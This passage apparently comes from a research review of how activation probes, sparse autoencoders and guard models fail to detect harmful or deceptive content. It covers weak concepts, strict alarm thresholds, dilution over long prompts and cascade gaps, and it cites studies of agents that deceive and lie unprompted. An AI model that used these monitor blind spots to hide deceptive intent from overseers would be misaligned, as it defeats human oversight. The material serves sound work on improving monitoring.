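Researchers responded with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality and should therefore absorb less. Later results suggest that absorption was only part of the problem. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also falls as they get wider, and Bolik and colleagues found that they lose latents to adjectives in much the same way as other types of SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes recall easier to study by building activations from 16,384 known concepts, many in hierarchies like the one behind "short", so researchers can check each latent against the concepts known to be present.

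### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Several comparisons in 2025 found that plain probes outperform SAEs, as we would expect if SAEs miss this much. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.940, and SAE latents chosen by their written descriptions had 0.695. When only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, the probes' F1 scores were 0.68–0.73 and the SAEs' were 0.24–0.32.

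Most of that gap does not come from the cutoff. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples instead of descriptions to choose the latent, the SAEs' AUROC rose to 0.917, closing nine-tenths of the gap with the probes. So the original latents were mostly the wrong ones to watch, as the misreading view would predict. They attribute at least part of the poor result to the automatic descriptions. However, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so these concepts were easy to detect from the text alone.

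Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect a more relevant target, harmful intent, in prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which is partly why the team cut back its basic research on SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) likewise found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activations. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

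None of these comparisons isolates the loss at the cutoff. That would require comparing detection using a single latent's raw score with detection using the same latent's score after selection, which would be an easy experiment to run.

### Probes at stricter thresholds

A probe has no cutoff until the operator sets an alarm threshold, but its recall can then fall just as sharply. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that deceive under pressure. The researchers replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

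Nearly 38% of the cases scored in the narrow band between the two thresholds. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would give a recall of about 79% at the first threshold and 71% at the second. The actual fall in recall is far steeper, though the comparison is rough because the study counts false alarms per turn and detections per transcript.

Other monitors also miss many cases when few false positives are allowed. A risk probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) caught 51.7% of harmful cases at a false positive rate of up to 10%, 32.4% at up to 5%, and 12.0% at up to 1%. The high-stakes probes in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* had low recall at a 1% false positive rate on all but one test dataset.

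These figures are indirect evidence of how recall depends on a concept's strength, because a probe that loses two-thirds of its detections when the threshold rises slightly would also lose them if the concept became slightly weaker. But the studies report false positive rates and not the distance between thresholds, so we can't use the results to plot recall against strength.

### The missing curve

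No published study appears to have varied the strength of a safety-relevant concept step by step and plotted a probe's recall at a fixed false positive rate. The closest substitute is *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), which added concepts to models' activations and trained the models to report them.

For each concept, such as London, they computed the difference between the activation for a prompt asking about it and the average activation for neutral words. They then added a multiple $\alpha$ of this difference, $v$, to one token's activation. If ordinary activations vary according to a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$, the best possible detector's performance depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

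$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

This is the concept's strength relative to how much activations vary along its direction for other reasons. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the ratio.

Gemma 2 9B reported almost no concepts when the strength $\alpha$ was below 1, and over 90% of them at 2. This rise is at least roughly as steep as that of an ideal detector with a 1% false positive rate, which would catch about 8% at strength 0.5 and 30% at strength 1 if it caught 90% at strength 2. In the main test, none of the seven models reported a concept when the researchers had added nothing. This implies a strict threshold, which would help explain the sharp rise.

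A strength of 1 equals the whole difference made by asking about the concept outright, so it is not faint. But the models had learned to report tampering, and a good tampering detector should not report a concept that is no stronger than normal text would make it. The curve therefore doesn't show that models fail to notice concepts at ordinary strength. An operator can infer little about a deception probe from the location of the threshold, though the probe's recall may fall just as steeply.

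Whether Gemma reported a concept depended on the added vector's direction as well as its strength. When the researchers computed the vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length, Gemma reported at least 64% of those whose cosine with the original direction was about 0.7 or higher, but at most 9% of those with a cosine below 0.3. This fits the misreading view, which predicts that a model will miss even a strong concept if its direction is unfamiliar.

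A model's report also differs from a probe's score. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which plots similar curves, found that detection rates rose when the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests. Some of the original misses may have come from reluctance to answer rather than from a weak signal. The curves also differed between directions, so a curve for London can't be used in place of a curve for deception.

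Comparing blatant cases with subtle ones can also reveal natural differences in strength. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares lies that models were instructed to tell with lies they told unprompted. The detectors' AUROC was 0.90–1.00 on the instructed lies and 0.53–0.72 on the unprompted ones, which mostly misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing.

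We would expect this pattern if subtle lies were weakly present, but they differ from blatant lies in more than strength. For the larger model, AUROC on unprompted lies was 0.72 with a detector trained on the model's own responses and 0.53 with one trained on other responses, so part of the loss came from the training data. Some of the labels are also debatable. According to the researchers, several of the missed lies reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does, so a low score may be correct for them.

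## Concepts carried by only a few tokens of a long text

When a harmful request takes up ten tokens of a thousand-token prompt, a monitor that averages its token scores will usually miss it. The three views differ on where the signal is lost. The surrounding text may weaken the concept inside the model, in which case no way of combining the scores will recover it. Or the concept may still be strong at its own tokens and be hidden only by the averaging, which an operator can easily change. Tests on very long prompts mostly support the second explanation, at least when the concept sits in one compact passage.

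### Five ways to combine token scores

Let $s_j$ be a probe's score for token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens. These are the main ways to pool the scores into one:

| Pooling | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ |
| Moving average | $\max_j e_j$, where $e_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)e_{j-1}$ and $e_0 = 0$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, where $a_j = e^{q \cdot h_j} / \sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}$ |
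| Hard maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
| Rolling window | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$ |

In the moving average, $\alpha$ sets how quickly earlier tokens lose influence. In attention pooling, $h_j$ is the token's activation, and the query $q$ is a learned vector that determines how much weight each token gets. The rolling window averages each run of $w$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

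Suppose ten tokens in a row score 5 and the other 990 tokens score 0. The mean is 0.05. The hard maximum is 5, and so is the result of a ten-token rolling window. A moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$ climbs to 4.995 by the tenth token. For attention, suppose $q \cdot h_j$ is 5 on the concept's tokens and 0 elsewhere, so that each of the ten gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of a harmless token. The score is then

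$$\frac{10 \times 148.4 \times 5}{10 \times 148.4 + 990} \approx 3.0$$

With attention, dilution still occurs, but only in longer texts. If the same ten tokens appear in a text of 100,000 tokens, the many harmless tokens together outweigh them, and the score falls to 0.07.

### Why the highest score raises false alarms

Without noise, taking the hard maximum and setting a threshold of 4 separates the two kinds of text perfectly. Suppose instead that each token's score is normally distributed around its 0 or 5, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 1,000 harmless scores is then typically about 6.4, so the same threshold flags practically every harmless text. To flag only 1% of harmless texts, the operator has to raise the threshold to 8.5, which most of the concept's own tokens don't reach.

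| Pooling | Score without noise | Recall at 1% FPR, ten tokens in a row | Recall at 1% FPR, ten tokens far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 6% | 6% |
| Moving average | 5.0 | 96% | 18% |
| Hard maximum | 5.0 | 33% | 33% |
| Rolling window | 5.0 | almost 100% | 3% |

Attention is missing from the table because its recall depends on how well the query picks out the right tokens.

The rolling window does best on a compact passage because averaging ten tokens cuts the noise by a factor of about three while leaving the signal at 5. When the ten tokens are far apart, each window contains at most one of them, and the advantage disappears. The choice of pooling therefore depends partly on whether the concept's tokens are expected to be close together or spread out.

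The difference grows with text length. In a text of a million tokens, the hard maximum needs a threshold of about 11.2 to keep false alarms at 1%, and its recall drops to 2%. The rolling window needs a threshold of only about 3.5, and its recall is still 99%. An operator who kept the hard maximum's old threshold of 8.5 would flag almost every harmless text of that length. Real token scores are correlated, so the true figures would be less extreme.

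### Probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported how well probes that use these kinds of pooling, with some variations, detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, because storing and loading activations for long prompts takes a lot of resources. They used a separate set of short prompts, containing attacks and ordinary traffic, to choose each probe's threshold and the best of 100 training runs. When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

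The test data included conditions absent from the probes' training data. The long harmless prompts were real coding requests combined with whole code repositories, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks were harmful requests inserted into similar material. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
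|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The two linear probes make the cleanest comparison because both learn by averaging token scores and differ only in how they pool the scores at test time. Changing the pooling cut missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so hundreds of thousands of tokens of code had not erased the concept from the activations at the request's own tokens. It also raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.6%, so some of the gain may come from an effectively looser threshold. The rolling-window probe is better evidence because it missed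 only 3.0% of long attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.2%.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed nearly nine in ten long attacks, as expected from the dilution in the example. This contradicts their statement that attention probes "overtrigger" on long prompts.

MultiMax, designed to fix this, gives the probe several learned directions, takes the highest token score along each, and adds up the results. It missed 0.4% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for the attention probe. But it also raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of short ones. A version with 20 directions missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts, and taking a maximum over 900,000 tokens gives harmless text far more chances to exceed them.

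Because false alarms count so heavily, MultiMax had a higher overall test error (5.35%) than the attention probe (3.53%). The rolling-window probe had the lowest error of the three (2.64%), and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. It averages over ten tokens, as in the example, but weights them by attention. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program, started from an attention probe and arrived at max pooling on its own.

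Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. This result is also evidence against the idea that the concept had faded, since the query could learn to find the request when trained on long examples.

The threshold still matters when pooling is good. When the researchers repeated the selection with missed attacks given a fifth of the weight, the rolling-window probe's false alarms on long prompts fell from 1.2% to 0.4%, but its missed long attacks rose from 3.0% to 10.0%. For the probe that AlphaEvolve designed, false alarms fell from 1.7% to 0.25% and missed long attacks rose from 4.8% to 30.3%.

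The test also suits these probes, because each long attack contains a complete and explicit request in one place. It is weak evidence of how they would perform on an agent whose misconduct consists of a few scattered words. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

In a more recent design, Alfano and colleagues pass the activations through a small recurrent network that updates a running summary of the conversation at each token. This is like a moving average, except that the probe learns what to keep. They trained the probe on agent transcripts of up to 221,000 tokens, with separate labels for each request or action. At the setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless test transcripts.

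Its detection still declined as more text came before a passage, as did detection by every other method in the comparison. That could mean long contexts weaken the concept in the model after all. However, only 29 transcripts had passages with at least 128,000 tokens before them, and later passages differ in content from earlier ones, so Alfano and colleagues don't attribute the decline to length alone.

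### Dilution in models that read the text

Dilution can also happen inside a model. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured it in guard models, which are language models trained to label a text safe or unsafe. The paper didn't test activation probes, so its figures are not miss rates for probes.

The researchers inserted short safe or unsafe passages into harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Averaged across 15 guard configurations, recall of unsafe content fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest, while the share of safe texts labelled safe barely changed. Recall fell only from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, but from 86% to 0.1% for WildGuard-7B. Part of the drop was a formatting problem, because at the longest length some models often gave answers that the researchers couldn't interpret and counted as wrong.

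In another test, long texts were filled with copies of the same unsafe passage to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Recall fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a drop of 51 percentage points when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss with harmless filler therefore came from the shrinking share of unsafe text.

A guard model bases its answer on the activation at the last token, so information about the unsafe passage has to reach that token through attention. In the six models that Chen and Hu's team examined internally, the share of the last token's attention that went to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. Recall rose from 48% to 70% when the models saw only the unsafe passage, but fell to 24% when they saw only an equally short piece of random filler, so the shorter input did not cause the improvement. Splitting the text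 into chunks and checking each one also improved detection.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) found a similar pattern in three small general-purpose models. Asked to list the harmful sentences in a prompt, the models missed more of them as the prompt grew longer and those sentences became sparser.

The guard results are consistent with the Gemini results if the concept is represented more weakly at the last token than at the tokens where it occurs. A probe that reads only the last token would then have the same weakness as a guard model. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found direct evidence of this in three open models. Probes missed some harmful requests when applied only to the final token, but detected them when applied to the requests' own tokens.

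Taking the highest score over all tokens also flagged every harmless test prompt. Doda had kept the threshold meant for a single token, but a stricter one would have had little room above the harmless prompts' highest scores, which averaged 0.998 out of 1 for Llama-3.1-8B. These prompts were chosen to sound dangerous, so the figure overstates the problem for ordinary traffic. A method that tracked how activations changed across the prompt recovered 90–94% of the missed cases and flagged 6–15% of the same harmless prompts.

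### Concepts that need the whole text

The hard maximum also fails when the evidence is not concentrated in a few tokens. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* compared six kinds of pooling on Llama-3.3-70B: the last token, the mean, the maximum, a 40-token rolling window, attention, and a softmax, which weights each token by its own score. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with AI assistants.

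Attention, softmax and the mean were the only methods that used every token. They did best, with small differences between them. The last-token method consistently did badly. The maximum and the rolling window came close to those three on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words there reveal the stakes.

A single word can also cause a false positive. A question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit scored as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the result. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same fault in probes that respond mainly to keywords, which mistook discussions of game strategy for harmful intent. Max pooling makes this worse because one such word can decide the score for the whole text.

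At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and even the best language model reading the text caught only 55%, so pooling was not the main limit on the probes. The concept is hard to define, and the labels came from GPT-4o.

In other comparisons, no single method was best. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which used texts of at most 512 tokens, reading the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum over tokens and 0.853 for the mean. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that, on answers about 740 tokens long, detectors of false statements did better when they combined many tokens than when they read a fixed position. The maximum beat the mean on one model and tied with it on another. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental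 topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

Some of these results reflect how the researchers trained the probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum score across tokens did worse than using the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But the researchers fitted the probe's direction only to last tokens, so the result mainly shows that this direction doesn't suit other tokens. A direction fitted to every token might have done better, but they did not test one.

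The evidence therefore supports using the maximum, preferably over short windows, when a concept appears in one compact passage of a long text. The maximum offers little benefit on short texts that resemble the training data. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on 12 ordinary classification datasets with Gemma-2-9B, and attention had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.969 for the versions that used a maximum.

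### Cases that never get a second look

Operators can afford more false alarms from a probe if a more accurate monitor checks its alarms. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe's pooled score $S$ decides whether a language model reads the prompt:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } S \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's judgement} & \text{if } \tau_1 < S < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } S \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

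The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its test error was lower than that of the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though with wide error bars. A cascade can beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts than the best version did raised the error, because Gemini 2.5 Flash gets some prompts wrong that the probe gets right.

The language model can correct the probe only on the prompts it receives. Suppose the cascade passes texts that score below 1 as harmless, flags those that score above 4, and sends the rest to the language model. In the ten-token example without noise, the hard maximum gives a score of 5, so the probe flags the text immediately. Attention gives 3.0, so the language model decides. The mean gives 0.05, so the cascade passes the text without sending it to the language model, even if the request would have been obvious to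 a reader. At 100,000 tokens, attention gives only 0.07, and the cascade passes the text in the same way.

If the language model catches a fraction $r$ of the true cases it receives, the cascade's recall is

$$P(S \geq \tau_2) + r\,P(\tau_1 < S < \tau_2) \;\leq\; 1 - P(S \leq \tau_1)$$

where the probabilities are for true cases. If half of them score above the upper cutoff, 20% fall between the cutoffs and 30% fall below, a language model that catches 90% of what it sees gives a recall of 68%. A perfect one would raise that only to 70%.

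Lowering $\tau_1$ helps, and a cascade makes this practical up to a point. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a single cutoff. During a month-long trial on real traffic, its probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. In the earlier interference example, a concept at strength 0.5 passed the threshold 94% of the time when the false positive rate was set at 5%, but only 30% of the time when it was set at 0.01%. A loose first stage therefore lets through many moderately weak cases that a strict one would miss. The second stage can still miss them, because the system's final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, so a low probe score still makes an alarm less likely.

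For fainter concepts, the first stage has to send many more harmless requests to the second stage to include most of the true cases. At strength 0.2 in the same example, when 5% of harmless requests go to the second stage, only 36% of true cases do. Reaching 90% would mean sending half of all harmless requests, which defeats the purpose of using a first stage to save compute.

The high-stakes study instead sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model. This worked on test sets where half the conversations were high-stakes, because the probe was least certain near the median. When true cases are rare, the median lies among harmless requests, so this rule would send those to the language model.

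To estimate how many true cases fall below the lower cutoff, an operator has to check a sample of the requests that scored below it. If ten requests in a million are true cases and three of those ten score below the cutoff, a random sample of 100,000 low-scoring requests would contain 0.3 missed cases on average.

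## Whether a concept too weak to detect can still change behaviour

A concept that stays below every cutoff matters mainly if it still changes the model's behaviour. There is good reason to think networks suppress small signals, but a model's output can shift at strengths where its self-reports contain nothing unusual. The experiments so far mostly use much stronger signals than a faint concept would produce.

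### Why a network has to suppress interference

In the earlier worked example, 100 concepts are present at strength 1 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, so the readout for an absent concept is zero plus cross-talk with a standard deviation of 0.156. Suppose the layer can represent a million concepts in total, and the next layer uses each readout to compute one new concept, which it writes along a new random direction. If the next layer passes on every readout unchanged, nearly a million absent concepts each add a small error. These errors add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.156 \approx 156$. Every readout in the next layer then has cross-talk with a standard deviation of 156/64, or about 2.4, so a concept at strength 1 would be lost in the noise after one step.

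If each unit outputs zero unless its readout exceeds 0.8, an absent concept passes about once in 6.5 million readouts, so usually none of the million absent concepts passes. A concept at strength 1 still passes 90% of the time, but one at strength 0.3 passes only 0.07% of the time.

A monitor for that one concept, with its threshold at 0.36, would detect it 34% of the time. The monitor can use a lower threshold than the network because it has to avoid false activations of only one concept, while the network has to avoid them for a million. If real networks worked exactly like this, most concepts too weak for a well-aligned probe to detect would also be too weak to affect the model.

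### Activation plateaus

Researchers call this suppression "error correction". If it occurs, a small change to an activation should have little effect on the output. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) tested this by rotating activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's next-token predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and this range of little change is called an activation plateau. When the rotation started from an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance, the predictions began to change immediately.

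A 40-degree rotation is large, since it adds a component equal to 64% of the activation's length. In the worked example, a well-aligned probe with a 1% false positive rate has a 99% chance of detecting a component only 7% of the activation's length. With GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the same calculation gives a component of 17%, or a rotation of about ten degrees. On this rough comparison, the probe is much more sensitive than the model.

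But these curves test random directions rather than concepts, and KL divergence exaggerates their flatness. It compares two sets of predicted probabilities and grows with the square of a small change, so a tenth of the change gives about a hundredth of the divergence, even in a network with no error correction. The contrast with artificial activations is better evidence, because the same measure applies to both. Heimersheim also reported that rotations towards other real activations took effect sooner than random ones, but became less confident in this after a later study with better baselines.

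Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked a more precise question: does a change along one concept's direction have more effect than an equally large change spread over two? Most of their concept directions came from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated activations at layer 2, usually in Gemma-2-9B, and found the angle at which the change near the end of the network reached about half its maximum. They then fitted the response to a perturbation $v$ with

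$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is a candidate direction, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it and $F$ is some function. If $p$ is 2, mixtures are as effective as pure directions, after allowing for differences in sensitivity. If $p$ is larger, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be larger by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$ to have the same effect.

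| Directions | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

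The result for matched prompts held in all six models tested, the largest with 9 billion parameters. So the models seem to favour concept directions, as error correction predicts, but the measured preference is mild. Even if the formula held for a perturbation spread over 100 directions, at $p = 2.42$ that perturbation would need to be only about 1.5 times as large as one along a single direction to have the same effect. The true preference may be stronger, because $p$ is lower when measured along directions that only approximate the concept directions. In a toy network with known concepts, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

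These results don't show that models ignore faint concepts. The test measured how large a perturbation must be to cause a large response, not the smallest perturbation that has any effect. It also showed that a concept has more influence than the same amount of mixed interference. In the paper's example with directions for wealth and gender, the concept directions had more effect than random ones for at least 63% of inputs at every angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause, such as the network generally tending to pull unusual activations back towards typical ones.

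### Asking a model whether it notices

Concept injection tests sensitivity through the model's own reports. Like Fonseca Rivera and Africa, researchers add a multiple of a concept's vector to the activations, but they usually don't train the model to report it. They tell the model that they may have injected a "thought" and ask whether it detects one. Lindsey introduced the test at Anthropic in 2025. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20% of the time in those experiments.

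Two later studies give rates for open models at several strengths. The Gemma results below come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The others come from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which counted only coherent answers.

| Model | Strength | Injections reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 39% | 0% |
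| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 3–6 | under 25% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 7–10 (average) | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 3.5–6 (average) | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |

Strengths are only roughly comparable between models. Llama and Qwen produced no false positives, but they had so few control trials that their true false positive rates could be as high as about 6% and 10%, respectively.

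Lederman and Mahowald left strengths 3 to 6 out of their main analysis of Llama 405B because the model so rarely reported anything. Yet a strength of 3 is three times the difference in activations between a prompt about the concept and neutral prompts, so a probe that can tell those prompts apart should easily detect the injection. Gemma 2 9B, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report injections, reached 90% at strength 2, so an untrained model's reports are a poor guide to what a model could detect.

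### Reports are not the same as influence

A model can answer "no" when asked about an injection that has changed its computation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed the injection, and then asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. They also converted the activations at each layer directly into predicted words. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three.

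Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where Qwen and Llama 405B denied that there had been an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials. Gemma's increase from 10.8% to 63.8% is consistent with this pattern, although some of the gain came with more false reports.

A model's answers can also shift without the model having detected anything. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B. At strength 5 in the first layer, injection raised the log-odds of answering "yes" to the detection question by 3.19. It raised them by 3.22 on factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so the apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes". That shift is still a change in behaviour. From the model's average log-odds of −3.96, it would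 raise the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 32%, though "no" would remain more likely.

The model did better when Hahami and colleagues asked questions that it couldn't answer correctly through a general shift alone. It identified which of ten sentences contained an injection up to 88% of the time, and which of two injections was stronger up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made in later layers.

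A model can also notice a disturbance without knowing what it is. Of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses about the injected concept, 75% were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it still reported injections about as often, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. A report therefore seems to depend on a general sign that something is unusual, while the concept influences the text by a partly separate route. That influence on the text matters more for monitoring, because an agent can act on an intention to deceive without noticing it.

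### How behaviour changes with strength

Steering adds a concept vector to change what a model does, so it measures influence more directly. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which the steered activation feeds straight into the output. In that model, adding the vector with strength $\alpha$ changes the odds between any two next tokens $z$ and $z'$ as follows:

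$$\frac{P_\alpha(z)}{P_\alpha(z')} = \frac{P_0(z)}{P_0(z')}\;e^{\alpha\,[M(z)-M(z')]}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ after texts with the concept, minus the same average after texts without the concept. Any nonzero strength changes the odds between tokens with different values of $M$, so the concept has some effect however weak it is.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also steered eleven language models, and the share of responses showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength rose. They point out that sampling can hide a real change in probabilities, so the flat lower end of the curve may not be a threshold. At each strength, they generated 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, or 384 in total. If a faint concept raised the rate of some misconduct from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the expected number of cases in that sample would rise from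 about 0.4 to 0.8, which is too small a change to notice. Over a million tasks, the same increase would mean 1,000 extra cases.

General measures of performance miss small effects for a different reason. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, near zero, the average prediction loss in their simplified model grows with the square of the strength, and the loss in real models followed the same U shape. Reducing the strength to a tenth reduces the shift in log-odds to a tenth, but the extra loss to a hundredth. A concept could therefore make one rare action more likely with almost no visible effect on general performance.

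The simplified model leaves out the later layers, where error correction would happen. In a real transformer, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so an added vector also has a direct route to the output. Later layers can still cancel it, and Hahami and colleagues found that an injected vector's contribution decayed roughly exponentially from layer to layer. We therefore can't use the formula to calculate how much of a faint concept survives.

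*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of emotion vectors rose steadily with steering strength, and that behaviour visibly flipped at one strength and the output collapsed at a higher one. This fits the idea that a concept can influence a model before its behaviour visibly changes, although steering small models towards emotions is weak evidence about misconduct in large ones.

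### Removing what is already there

Steering makes an artificial change to the model's activations, so a more natural test is to remove latents that are only weakly active and measure how the output changes. A test like this, with latents grouped by how strongly they activate, seems to be missing from the literature, and related work shows why it would need care.

A latent's average activation doesn't determine the effect of removing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that the estimated effect is the sum of a term based on mean activation and a covariance, which can be positive or negative. In tests on SAEs for four models, the covariance was larger than the mean-activation term for a substantial share of the selected latents. This could happen, for example, if a latent is inactive on most inputs but active on the few where the output depends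 on it.

Removing latents one at a time can also miss a joint effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced Gemma's reports to "gate" features, which push the model towards answering "no", and to hundreds of thousands of weaker features that suppress the gates when an injection occurs. Removing the top-ranked weak features reduced detection only modestly, but removing all the weak features that feed the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

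### Why the model's limit and the monitor's can differ

That circuit shows how a model could use evidence too weak for a linear probe to detect reliably on a single token. Suppose a concept has strength 0.1 on each of 100 tokens. In the worked example, a probe with a 1% false positive rate detects it on any one token only 5% of the time. An attention head that averages information from all 100 tokens reduces independent cross-talk tenfold, which makes the concept almost certain to be detectable. Error correction on the individual tokens doesn't prevent this if the averaging happens before any unit applies a cutoff. A monitor can also average across tokens, but it has to include the right ones.

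Nonlinear units further extend what the model can detect. A linear rule detects an injection by its position along one direction. If adding the vector for concept A minus concept B raises the score, adding B minus A must lower it, so at most one of them can trigger a report. Yet for pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both A minus B and B minus A triggered a report in 23.3% of cases. The model also doesn't have to keep false alarms to 1%.

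Conversely, a probe can use information that the model ignores, because the probe is trained only to predict a label. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compared the weights that probes gave to active latents with the measured effect of slightly changing those latents. The weights were typically more than 100 times larger. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested the same distinction by removing the latents a probe relies on, those to which the output is most sensitive, and random sets of the same size. As its title indicates, being able to read a property from activations doesn't show that the property drives behaviour.

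Whether a probe detects a concept doesn't establish whether that concept affected the model's behaviour. For a single concept on a single token, error correction makes it more plausible that the monitor can detect signals too weak to change behaviour. When evidence is spread across many tokens or latents, the model may well respond to signals too weak for the monitor to detect.

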